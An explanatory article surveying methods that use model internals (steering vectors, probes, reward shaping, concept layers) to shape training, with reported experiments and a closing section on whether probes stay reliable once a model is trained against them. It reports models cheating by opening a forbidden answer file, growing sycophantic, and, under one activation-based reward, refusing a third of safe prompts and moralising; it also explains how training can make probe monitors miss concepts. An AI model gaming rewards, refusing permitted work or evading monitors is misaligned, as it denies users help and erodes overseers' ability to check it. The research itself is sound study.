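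Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data but not the answers. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. For overconfidence, for example, Bhalla and colleagues told the model to state everything with certainty and avoid qualifiers. Suppose that training would normally raise a model's rate of flattery from 50% to 73%, and that before training the model already flatters 73% of the time when told to. With the instruction in place, the model already flatters as often as the data would train it to, so training doesn't change the weights to increase flattery. When the instruction is removed, the model goes back to 50%.

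That ideal case depends on a prompt that produces the trait about as strongly as the data do. The method suits traits that are easy to ask for, and it is the only one of the four that needs neither a classifier nor access to activations. But it isn't dependable. Bhalla and colleagues left it out of their experiments on refusing harmful requests because they couldn't get consistent improvements from it.

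A developer with access to the activations can supply the trait there instead, by adding a steering vector for flattery at one layer while the model trains:

h ← h + m · v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction for flattery and m is the strength. To keep the model from learning flattery, she steers it towards flattery during training. The vector makes flattering answers likely without any change to the weights, so the flattery should disappear when she removes the vector after training. To strengthen a trait she wants, she steers against it, so that the weights have to change to compensate.

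Steering requires a known direction for the concept, and the result depends on which answers are steered during training. Bhalla and colleagues wanted to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, although their data sometimes marked the refusal as the worse answer. When they steered on the chosen answers, the trained model became less responsive to the refusal vector. They got better results by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers, where the data had been teaching the model not to refuse. They suspect that steering at a fixed layer makes training favor changes that work around the vector, whereas changing the reward doesn't restrict how the model learns to meet the new goal.

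Reward shaping makes that change by subtracting a concept score from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

The score s can come from a probe, an SAE feature or the projection of an activation onto a steering vector, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the two-answer example, let s be 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one. Flattery then rises to 62% with a λ of 0.5, stays at its original 50% with a λ of 1, and falls to 27% with a λ of 2. So reward shaping can reduce a trait further than filtering can, and it can strengthen a trait if the sign is reversed. It suits a developer who has a reliable score and wants to control how far the behaviour moves. However, the model now trains against the tool that the developer uses to inspect it, which may make the tool less reliable afterwards.

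### Training on pairs without a reward function

Many developers skip the separate reward function and train on preference pairs directly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Bhalla and colleagues used, the loss for one pair is −log σ(d). Here d measures how far training has raised the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To explain away a concept, they add a term:

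−log σ(d + λ · A)

A measures how much more the steering vector or the inoculation prompt favours the chosen answer than the rejected one. Each pair's effect on the weights is scaled by 1 − σ(d + λ · A). At the start of training d is 0, so without the extra term this factor is 0.5. If λ · A is 2, because the chosen answer is much more flattering, the factor falls to 0.12 and the pair has only about a quarter as much effect. If both answers are equally flattering, A is 0 and the pair keeps its full effect.

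### When concepts overlap

These calculations assume that the concepts are independent. Suppose the flattery probe also reacts to ordinary courtesy and gives a correct, courteous answer a score of 0.5. With a λ of 1, reward shaping cuts that answer's reward from 1 to 0.5, so the model becomes ruder as well as less flattering.

When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold type or tables, the others usually declined too, apparently because the classifiers had learned to detect decorated text in general. Using SAE features affected the other habits less but also reduced the target habit less, probably because one feature might cover bold type in web text while another covers it in scientific typesetting, so a developer who picks only one misses part of the habit. The researchers think future methods will need to represent how concepts nest inside one another.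 A developer may want a model to stop deferring to false claims but stay polite and still agree with users who are right, and a single score for "agreeable" can't represent that distinction.

A method that looks simpler than changing the data or the reward is to find the direction for the unwanted concept and delete it from each gradient, so that no update moves the weights that way. In his essay for Goodfire, where Bhalla and colleagues also did their work, McGrath argues that this eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. In the example, deleting the direction doesn't remove the extra point for flattery, as explaining away does. The flattering answer still gets a reward of 2 and the plain one a reward of 1, so training still favors any other change to the weights that produces flattery.

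Scoring each answer for a concept is of little use for deciding what to remove if no individual answer shows the trait. This can happen when a model picks up a habit from a slight but consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers across a whole dataset. In one such case, involving excessive agreement with users, filtering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping did about as well as training more gently.

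### What a model expresses and what it relies on

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) approaches that case by adding rules about reliance, meaning which concepts may affect a decision. Reward shaping as described so far enforces a rule about expression, meaning which concepts may appear in a model's outputs or activations. Under a reliance rule, a program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but must not base its score on it.

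A model may need to detect something that it should not express or reward. To refuse a dangerous request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, but its answer should express nothing harmful. A reward model may detect that an answer agrees with the user, but it shouldn't score the answer higher for that reason. If a developer tried to fix the reward model by removing every trace of agreement from its activations, they would remove information that it may need for other purposes.

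In both cases, training minimises the usual task loss plus a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ · ω

For a rule about expression, ω is the average amount of the concept that a probe detects in what the model writes. For a rule about reliance, ω is the average of ν², where ν is how much the decision changes when only the concept changes.

Suppose the résumé screener's activation has two numbers, one for experience and one for gender, and that the score is

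2 × experience + 0.5 × gender

An applicant with the activation (3, 1) scores 6.5. Replacing the gender number with another applicant's, −1, lowers the score to 5.5. So ν is −1 and the penalty is 1. Training can remove the penalty by moving the weight on gender from 0.5 to 0, after which both versions score 6. The activation is still (3, 1), so a probe could still read the applicant's gender from it. A rule against expressing gender in the activations would instead push the second number towards 0 for everyone.

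Besides swapping, a developer can compute ν as the gradient of the score along the gender direction, which is 0.5 here, or as that gradient multiplied by the amount of the concept present, which is 0.5 × 1. The product can reach zero because the screener stops using gender or because it stops representing gender. A developer who wants only the first has to choose a measure that doesn't reward erasing the concept, or prevent the penalty from adjusting the activation.

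Someone who can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the gender, can measure how much the score depends on gender without looking inside the model. Fel and colleagues argue that reliance can be judged only from the model's own computation, because an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it. Their argument holds for a judge who reads one decision at a time. Still, matched pairs of résumés are hard to write, because schools, hobbies and gaps in employment also hint at gender, and the developer would need many pairs to train on. Working on the activations avoids writing new résumés but has a similar weakness, because the chosen direction must change gender and nothing else.

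This makes the choice of direction important. A probe fitted to separate two groups as accurately as possible may use a different direction from the one along which activations move when the concept changes. The difference between the two groups' averages, as in the earlier example of medical texts, gives the direction of that movement if the two sets of examples are otherwise alike. When Fel and colleagues trained image models to ignore the background behind a bird, the difference of averages worked better than the fitted probes they tried. The direction that best detects a concept may therefore be the wrong one to use for removing the model's dependence on it.

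Rules about what a model relies on can also have conditions. Fel and colleagues took an image model that recognises a breed of spaniel and trained its final stage to rely on the dog's tongue when visible and on the ears otherwise. They used the model's own SAE features to determine which part of the rule applied to each picture, so nobody had to mark tongues and ears by hand. The dog rule has no practical use, but a developer of medical software might want a model to ignore a piece of equipment in some scans and rely on it in others.

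### Editing the weights

A developer can also change the weights of a finished model directly. This is attractive for small repairs, such as correcting an outdated fact about who runs a company, because it needs no new dataset or training run.

In its simplest form, an edit works on a single layer. The layer receives an activation k, multiplies it by a table of weights W and passes on the result, Wk. Suppose k is the activation for a question about who runs the company, and the developer wants the layer to pass on a new result, t. She can replace W with

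W′ = W + (t − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

Here k · k is the dot product of k with itself, and kᵀ is k written as a row. When the changed layer receives k, the added part contributes t − Wk to the original output Wk, so the result is t, as she intended.

The same formula gives the edit's side effects. For any other activation q, the edit changes the result by (t − Wk) multiplied by (k · q) / (k · k). If k is (1, 0) and q is (0.6, 0.8), that fraction is 0.6, so the result for q shifts by 60% of the change meant only for k. The activation q might come from a question about who founded the company, and the answer to that question should have stayed the same. Because networks store many concepts in overlapping directions, few activations will be completely unaffected.

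An edit can also change too few answers. If q is (0, 1), the fraction is 0 and nothing changes. This is a problem if q belongs to a question whose answer should also change, such as which company the new chief executive works for. The model might then name her when asked who runs the company but fail to name the company when asked where she works.

Deleting a concept has similar drawbacks. A developer can alter a layer so that it never writes anything along the direction for flattery, but this also removes the part of any other concept that lies along that direction. If flattery lies along (1, 0) and courtesy along (0.6, 0.8), the change reduces courtesy to (0, 0.8).

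More sophisticated edits are designed to disturb common activations less, but they can't avoid the trade-off where activations overlap. Ordinary training offers some protection because a training set usually includes examples of what the model should keep doing, and training on these corrects the weights when an update does damage. An edit by formula has no such correction, so the developer has to look for damage herself and will find it only in the behaviours she thinks to test.

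### Building readable concepts into the model

The methods described so far start with a trained model, and someone then has to discover its concepts. An alternative is to choose a list of concepts before training and build the model around it. Guide Labs took this approach with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model it described in August 2026. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it.

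The researchers first needed a list of concepts. A language model tagged millions of documents with short descriptions, which produced nearly 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label text with these concepts and used it to annotate more than a trillion tokens of training data.

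Inside Steerling-8B, a layer of concepts sits between the main network and the final step that scores possible next tokens. The score of a token y is a sum:

score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is whatever the listed concepts don't account for. Suppose the word "aspirin" scores 3.0, of which 1.8 comes from a concept for pain relief, 0.7 from one for pharmacies and 0.5 from ρ. If a user turns off the pain-relief concept, the score falls to exactly 1.2. Each concept's contribution is part of how the score is calculated, so nobody has to test separately whether the model used the concept.

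Madsen and colleagues claim that this lets a person both diagnose and correct a bad answer. The person looks at which concepts contributed to the answer, retrieves training data that resemble it, and then turns the responsible concepts up or down without retraining.

The retrieval step finds the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to that of the output, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these texts caused it. When a Claude model answered English prompts in Russian, the likely cause was a set of mismatched prompts and answers, but a search for texts similar to a Russian reply might well return ordinary Russian documents instead. Someone would still have to read the results, form a hypothesis and test it.

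The correction amounts to a permanent, labelled steering vector, so the weights don't change. That may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to avoid a topic. But if the training data contain an error, the next model trained on them will have the same fault.

The concept layer doesn't make the whole model readable either. Madsen and colleagues guarantee only how the concepts combine into an output, not how the network below decided which concepts were present. They also warn that a concept can carry hidden information. If a concept labelled "sports" also contained traces of gender, a résumé screener built this way could discriminate by gender while its explanation mentioned only sports. Some of the labels may also mean little to people. When nine annotators looked at the characteristic words for a sample of 100 concepts, they found a recognisable idea in 55% of their ratings and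 judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Developers have long worried that a readable design reduces performance. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer accounts for 4% of its parameters, and in tests on smaller models, the performance lost by adding the layer did not grow with model size. Guide Labs made these measurements itself, and its largest model is still small by commercial standards.

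A fixed list of concepts also helps developers repair a system because they can track the same concept from one version to the next. Two ordinary models that perform equally well can work differently inside, so a direction that represents flattery in one may represent nothing in its successor, and researchers have to search again after each retraining. If both versions are built around the same list, a developer who finds that a concept contributes too much in one can look it up in the next and see whether its contribution has changed.

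## Do changes guided by internals make models better in experiments?

To judge a change guided by internals, an experimenter needs to compare the changed model with one trained without the change. She should also try a change that needs no access to internals, such as rewriting the training prompts or having another model screen the data. Otherwise she can't tell whether looking inside was worth the effort. Finally, she has to test the model's other abilities, since a model may flatter users less simply because it has become worse at everything.

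Most experiments so far compare these changes with ordinary training. Fewer compare them with a strong alternative that doesn't need access to the model's internals. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, ran many of the experiments, so the comparisons behind each result are worth checking.

### Training on bad data without learning bad traits

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

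Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to prevent such changes, tested on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given the name and description of a character trait, an automated pipeline writes some prompts that draw out the trait and others that draw out its opposite. It records the model's activations during both sets of replies, and the difference between them is the persona vector, a steering vector for that trait. Most of the experiments concerned three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information).

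The researchers then built training sets designed to give the models bad traits. One consisted of wrong answers to maths questions, and a model trained on it became evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Subtracting the persona vector from the finished model's activations reversed the changes but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards, which Anthropic calls preventative steering, kept the bad traits from developing, with little or no drop in the MMLU score.

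A developer may not need activations for this. Bhalla and colleagues ran tests with planted traits that affected the answers to 5% of the training prompts, and inoculation prompting was among the more reliable methods, along with steering and reward shaping. But planted traits are easy for all these methods because the experimenter already knows what the trait is and can write a prompt or compute a vector for it.

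Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't require anyone to name the trait beforehand. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains, the developer first trains the model on the data in the ordinary way and subtracts its activations before training from its activations afterwards. She splits the difference into its main components, or into SAE features, reads the texts that activate each one most, and marks those that look unwanted. Then she trains on the same data while deleting the marked directions from the activations:

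h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the marked directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If the only marked direction is (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The deletion stops when training ends. Unlike preventative steering, ablation removes the unwanted trait during training, so that training can't build on it. The method needs a person or a language model to recognise the unwanted component from examples, so it will miss a component whose examples look ordinary.

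### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Developers can also use persona vectors to screen data before training. For each training example, they calculate

Δ = (a_data − a_own) · v

where a_data is the activation for the answer in the dataset, a_own is the activation for the answer that the model would have given by itself, and v is the direction of the trait. If the dataset's answer measures 5 along that direction and the model's own answer measures 2, then Δ is 3, and training on the example should push the model towards the trait.

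Anthropic applied this method to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and models trained on the lowest-scoring examples usually showed less. This held even after a language model removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. For instance, some requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and some answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. The activations therefore revealed examples that the language model had missed, but the experiment doesn't establish whether activations or a language model would do better alone.

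In their audit of Dolci, the open preference dataset, Bhalla and colleagues made similar predictions from SAE features. To test these predictions, they preference-trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, collected its answers before and after, and measured how much each group of features had changed. Their predictions about the dataset as a whole had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58. The researchers expected the lower figure because many of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data.

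Both figures are somewhat inflated, since the test prompts came from Dolci and the researchers used the same kind of SAE features to make the predictions and to measure the outcome. They also checked some predictions by other means. In the audit, they had found pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request, which suggested that training on Dolci would weaken a model's safeguards. On standard tests of harmful requests, the model did comply more often after preference training, as did three other models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so Dolci seems to have taught them to refuse less in general.

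The odder predictions, about particular prompts, were that the model would become more sycophantic about physics, write more fan fiction on questionable subjects, get better at naming the benchmark a question came from, and add more links to its answers on sensitive subjects. All four behaviours increased after training, and almost all the links were invented.

A language model might well have found the answers that help with dangerous requests just by reading a sample of Dolci, but it would have had more trouble finding the rare cases. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of Dolci appears in about 260 of its 260,000 pairs, so a random sample of a thousand pairs would contain about one. A developer could have a model read every pair, but would need to tell it what to look for. Bhalla and colleagues compared their predictions with what happened in training, but not with predictions from a model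 that had read the data.

### Correcting what the audit found

Predicting a fault was easier than removing it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to correct several of Dolci's effects and to strengthen one trait they chose themselves, playfulness. They measured general ability with OLMES, a suite of standard benchmarks.

| Behaviour | Most successful method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type, emojis, tables and similar formatting | Token filtering and reward shaping | Close to the rate before preference training, with little loss of ability |
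| Refusing harmful requests | Reward shaping | More refusals of harmful requests, usually without more refusals of harmless ones |
| Invented links | Best of the methods tried | A statistically significant fall |
| Physics sycophancy, questionable fan fiction, naming benchmarks | Best of the methods tried | Average falls that could be due to chance |
| Sycophancy in general | Reward shaping | Roughly the level before preference training, which was already high |
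| Playfulness | Reward shaping | A steady rise with the strength of the correction, and a roughly proportional loss of ability |

The formatting result is the weakest argument for looking inside. The researchers counted bold type and emojis with a text search, and a developer could use the same search to decide which tokens to filter out.

The results on refusals make a better case for using internals. Reward shaping worked fairly consistently on four models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and let the researchers choose how strongly the model would refuse. Inoculation prompting was too unreliable here to be a substitute. The researchers did not compare these methods with another common fix that needs no access to activations, which is adding good examples of refusals to the training data.

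The fan fiction example shows why it is risky to trace a behaviour to one part of the data. The researchers searched for suspicious words and deleted the relevant preference pairs, but preference training still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. They suspect that the model had learned the habit there and that other preference pairs, perhaps about fiction in general, strengthened it. The audit had correctly predicted what would happen, but deleting the examples it had found wasn't enough to prevent it.

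### A fault that no single example shows

Sycophancy was hard to correct in Dolci partly because few of the pairs displayed it. Fel and colleagues studied a purer case of this problem in OLMo 3, a family of open models that becomes much more sycophantic during preference training. In their test, the model answers a multiple-choice question, the user tells it that it is wrong, and the researchers count how often it changes its answer. (This measure treats every change as sycophancy, so a model that stubbornly defends its mistakes would also score well.)

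A language model that searched the preference data for sycophantic answers flagged less than 1% of the answers, and more of those were rejected answers than chosen ones. The trained model's sycophancy probably comes from how the pairs were made. In most pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on thousands of such pairs may teach a model to resemble the large model in every respect, including its sycophancy.

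Removing 30,000 pairs picked out by a sycophancy vector made only a small difference. Inoculation prompting and reward shaping did no better than training more gently. Penalising the model's reliance on the sycophancy direction worked much better. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as it was before preference training, and it gained about as much on six benchmarks as an ordinarily trained model. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering gave moderate results.

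This is some of the best evidence that changes guided by internals can do what other methods can't, because the researchers tried several competing methods and kept the data unchanged. However, the success depended on the formula for reliance. Multiplying the gradient by the amount of the concept present worked, but swapping the concept between examples or adding noise to it didn't. Also, if the suspected cause is right, a developer could fix the problem without reading activations by having a less sycophantic model write the chosen answers, though this would require producing a new dataset.

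The same case suggests a limit to methods that rely on someone recognising the bad component. The researchers had a language model label the tokens in the training data that most activated the sycophancy vector, and most of the labels were about formatting and sentence boundaries. A person choosing which directions to delete would probably have passed over the sycophancy vector.

### Shortcuts in pictures

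With images, it is easier to build a dataset on which ordinary training is bound to go wrong. Waterbirds is a standard test in which a model has to tell land birds from water birds. Fel and colleagues made a version with 2,066 training pictures in which every land bird appears against land and every water bird against water, so a model can fit the labels as well by using the background as by using the bird.

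The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinarily trained network, DINOv2, scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing. When they penalised reliance on the background at the network's last layer, the score rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the formula.

Balanced training data would also fix the problem. When the researchers kept the main network fixed and trained only the final stage, the penalties and the methods that delete the background direction both came close to the result from balanced data. A developer who can get enough pictures of ducks in forests therefore doesn't need to look inside the model. The penalty is for developers who can't, but even they need a few such pictures. The researchers found the background direction from 128 pictures, which showed each of 64 birds against both kinds of background.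 They didn't use the birds' labels, but a developer could easily label 64 birds and add the pictures to the training set.

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain that is visible on X-rays, so a classifier trained on chest X-rays may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. This shortcut could harm patients, because the classifier would be useless for those who have not been treated yet. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

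Here they also tried to automate the diagnosis. They trained an SAE on the image model, picked the 120 features that best separated the sick patients from the others, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rate how likely each feature was to be a spurious cue. It singled out drains, but also heart monitor wires, printed text and image borders. When they penalised reliance on the directions derived from these features, the resulting model did as well as the balanced classifier, and in several versions did better.

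The process still needed X-rays labelled for drains. The researchers used these labels to balance the 600 X-rays from which they calculated the directions, and they chose the best settings on a validation set that also had them. The test set contained only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's score by four percentage points. The penalty removed about as much of the harm from the shortcut as balanced data would have, but the classifier was still bad at finding collapsed lungs, since it was right only 56% of the time on its worst group.

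### What the 58% fall in hallucinations measures

Checking whether a chatbot's claims are true is slow and expensive, which makes truth hard to use as a reward in training. In a Goodfire experiment on hallucination, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the checking with probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, label a set of Gemma's claims, and trained the probes to reproduce the labels.

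The resulting system works in stages while Gemma writes a long answer:

1. One probe marks each factual claim, and another estimates whether it is false.
2. If a claim looks false, Gemma decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes a short remark such as a correction beginning "actually, let me check that".
3. Two more probes score the remark, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. During training, these scores supply the main part of the reward. During use, they can pick the best of 32 candidate remarks.
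4. The system inserts the remark into the answer, and Gemma continues writing from there.

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the study, reports that hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 prompts withheld from training. That figure is for the whole system, with the probes running and the remarks inserted. Comparing this system with other versions separates the effect of training from the effect of checking at run time.

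| Version | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes and inserted remarks | About 31% |
| Trained model with probes, but remarks kept out of the answer | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, inserted remarks and best of 32 | 58% |

Somebody who downloaded the trained model and used it normally would therefore get only the 10%. The largest part of the 58%, 35 percentage points, comes from the effect of inserted remarks on the rest of the answer. After correcting a mistake, the model avoids building on it and seems to become more careful. Much of that effect needs no training, since the original model already achieves a 24.9% reduction this way. But training also improves the remarks. Replacing the original model with the trained one in the full system raises the total reduction from about 31% to 58%, and only a small part of this gain comes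 from choosing among 32 candidates. Training therefore contributes 10 points when the model is used normally and somewhat under 27 in the full system.

The system also counts a claim as resolved if the model properly withdraws it, which is useful to a reader but doesn't supply the right fact. The system's probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and failed to resolve the other 42%.

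The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. With remarks inserted, the number fell to 59.1. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, but MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, which is slightly at odds with Goodfire's statement that there was "no degradation on standard benchmarks".

Prasad and colleagues tested one black-box alternative to the probe. They had Gemma rate its own candidate remarks in words and used the ratings to choose among them. With 256 candidates, choosing by probe resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations than choosing by rating. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a remark that was missing from its written ratings.

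Gemini with web search is a stronger competitor, and since the probes learned from its labels, there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate. The researchers estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The argument for looking inside the model here is therefore mostly about cost, which matters because developers can only train with a reward they can afford.

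Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. If it consistently mistakes some false claim for a true one, the probes will learn the mistake, training will reinforce it, and Gemini will miss it again when grading. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this worry. An evaluation with a different grader would reduce it further.

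### Cheating and harmful answers

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score, including cheating. Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was told not to open. After ten updates of ordinary training, the model opened the file every time, up from about 15%, and had stopped solving puzzles honestly.

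The researchers then computed a score for cheating from the model's activations and subtracted it from the reward. The model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles without it. Subtracting a score computed along a random direction made no difference. The puzzles solved without the file were solved honestly only in the sense that the model didn't open it. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also earn full marks by noticing that pattern.

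The effect carried over to chess puzzles in which a file the model was forbidden to open contained the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the arithmetic puzzles, it opened the file in 99% of attempts. The models trained with the cheating score, none of which had trained on chess, opened it in at most 0.4% of attempts and solved between 48 and 71% honestly.

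A program can detect this kind of cheating without using activations, by checking whether the model opened the file. In one comparison, Fel and colleagues used such a check to discard every attempt that involved cheating before calculating the update. This worked in only one of three runs. But discarding an attempt is a weaker measure than penalizing it, and the main comparison doesn't include a simple penalty for opening the file. The experiment also didn't test cheating that no simple program can detect, for which activations would be more useful.

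For harmful answers, the black-box methods used for comparison were stronger. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a reward based on how harmful its answers measured in the internals of a frozen copy of the model. They also trained it with two methods that need only a judge of the text. One uses pairs of answers ranked by the judge, and the other trains on the answers that the judge ranks highest.

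| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Harmfulness score (0 is best) | Safe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| Ranked pairs | 0.25 | 92% | 91% |
| Highest-ranked answers | 0.27 | 94% | 86% |
| Reward from activations | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |

The safe prompts sound alarming but are harmless. The reward from activations nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model also refused a third of the safe prompts in the new set. For each method, the researchers picked the least harmful version that still answered at least 80% of the first set of safe prompts and kept 95% of the original model's usefulness. The model trained on activations refused the full 20% of the first set that this rule allowed, while the others refused less, so the table doesn't show which method would be best at an equal rate of refusal. The researchers also ran each setting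 only once. When they trained for longer, the model began producing long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still earned good scores.

### Who has repeated these results

Goodfire ran the experiments on Dolci, OLMo, pictures, hallucination, cheating and harmful answers. It also sells Silico, a platform for designing models using interpretability. Its researchers report plenty of failures, including three repairs to Dolci whose results may have been due to chance, which makes their successes more credible. But the papers share several authors, and no outside group appears to have repeated the main results yet.

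Researchers outside Anthropic have made more use of its persona vectors. Goodfire's moderate result with preventative steering on OLMo partly confirms Anthropic's result, on a fault that nobody had planted. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the extraction method to checkpoints from the early training of an OLMo model. *Inoculation Adapters* includes new implementations of preventative steering and of a modified version of concept ablation. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) uses Anthropic's extraction pipeline unchanged to test whether steering during training makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, a side effect that MMLU can't detect. These papers show that other people can run the methods, but they aren't straightforward replications because they address different questions from the original.

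The language models in all these experiments were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, most of them 12 billion or fewer. Many of the faults were artificial. Repairs worked most completely where the researchers had created the fault themselves, as with the birds and the forbidden file, because they knew exactly which concept to target and could collect clean examples of it. The results were much more uneven in Dolci, where the faults came from a real training dataset and were mixed with other habits. The main exception is the sycophancy in OLMo, since it arose in a real training process and the penalty still prevented most of it.

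## Can a model still be inspected after it has been trained on what inspection found?

Several of the repairs in those experiments trained a model against the same kind of tool used to inspect it. A developer who lowers a model's reward whenever a probe detects cheating will probably want to use that probe later to check whether the finished model still cheats. But by then, the whole training run will have been pushing the probe's score down.

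This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A probe's score for cheating can fall because the model cheats less, or because the model's activations change so that the probe no longer detects the cheating. Fel and colleagues call the second outcome "circumvention" and prefer that word to "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to conceal. Circumvention can happen without intent because training shifts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and sometimes the easiest shift changes the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

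### The rule against training on internals

In a 2025 essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Critics of the practice have adopted the name and take it to mean that developers should never train on interpretability signals.

The rule protects a plan that Amodei discusses in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which is to use interpretability as a test set. In machine learning, a test set is material kept out of training so that it gives a fair measure of the model. If nobody trains on probes or SAE features, people can use them to check a finished model for lying or hidden aims. A developer who breaks the rule might get a somewhat better-behaved model, but she would lose the one tool that could reveal that all her other methods had failed.

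In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda (2026) accepts that this is the strongest worry but rejects a ban on research. He argues that all training optimises for an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that most people accept this when the training targets a model's outputs. He sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently, because whether to do so depends on facts that nobody has established. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also doubts that interpretability provides much of a test set to protect yet. He knows of no lie detector he trusts, and he considers the interpretability results in Anthropic's release reports experimental.

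The rule is also harder to keep than it sounds. Suppose a developer never trains on a probe but runs it on every finished model, rejects the models that fail, and adjusts the rewards until one passes. She is still selecting for models that score low on the probe. Fel and colleagues list this kind of adjustment among the threats to monitoring that ordinary post-training already creates. Anyone who acts on what an inspection finds applies some of this pressure, though it is much weaker than in direct training because a few pass-or-fail results carry far less information than a score on every answer.

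### Separate tools for training and testing

Thomas McGrath of Goodfire replies to the objection by proposing that developers train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training and testing suit different tools anyway, because a training tool has to use little enough compute to run at every step, while a test before release can be slow and use much more. He suggests, for example, training with sparse autoencoders and testing with activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length.

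He concedes that the tools can't be fully independent. Most of the successful ones share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a change that defeats one might defeat several. He also calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a leading commercial model.

That testing has barely begun. The studies below train against probes or directions in the activations, then check the result with other probes. Nanda says it is an open question whether training against a probe would make a different kind of tool, such as an activation oracle, less reliable. The tools that McGrath would reserve for testing are also weak at present. In the experiments with planted quirks, activation oracles missed the quirk more often than they found it, so they give limited reassurance even if no model has been trained against them.

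### Five levels of monitoring

People who argue about whether training ruins a probe are often asking different questions, such as whether the old probe still works or whether any probe could work. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitorability, which is how well someone can still read a concept from a model after the model has changed.

| Level | What the inspector uses |
|---|---|
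| 1 | The original probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or the output |

The earlier example of medical texts shows the difference between the first two levels. The medical texts averaged (3, 1) and the others (1, 1), so the probe read the first number and used a threshold of 2. Suppose that after further training the medical texts average (1, 3) and the others still average (1, 1). The original probe now reads 1 for both groups and never fires. But the concept has only moved to the second number. A researcher who collects the activations again and subtracts the averages gets (0, 2), and a new probe that reads the second number works as well as the old one did.

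For level 3, suppose a concept is present when the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and absent when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) in both groups, so subtracting gives nothing. No other linear probe will do better. Such a probe computes

w₁a + w₂b + c

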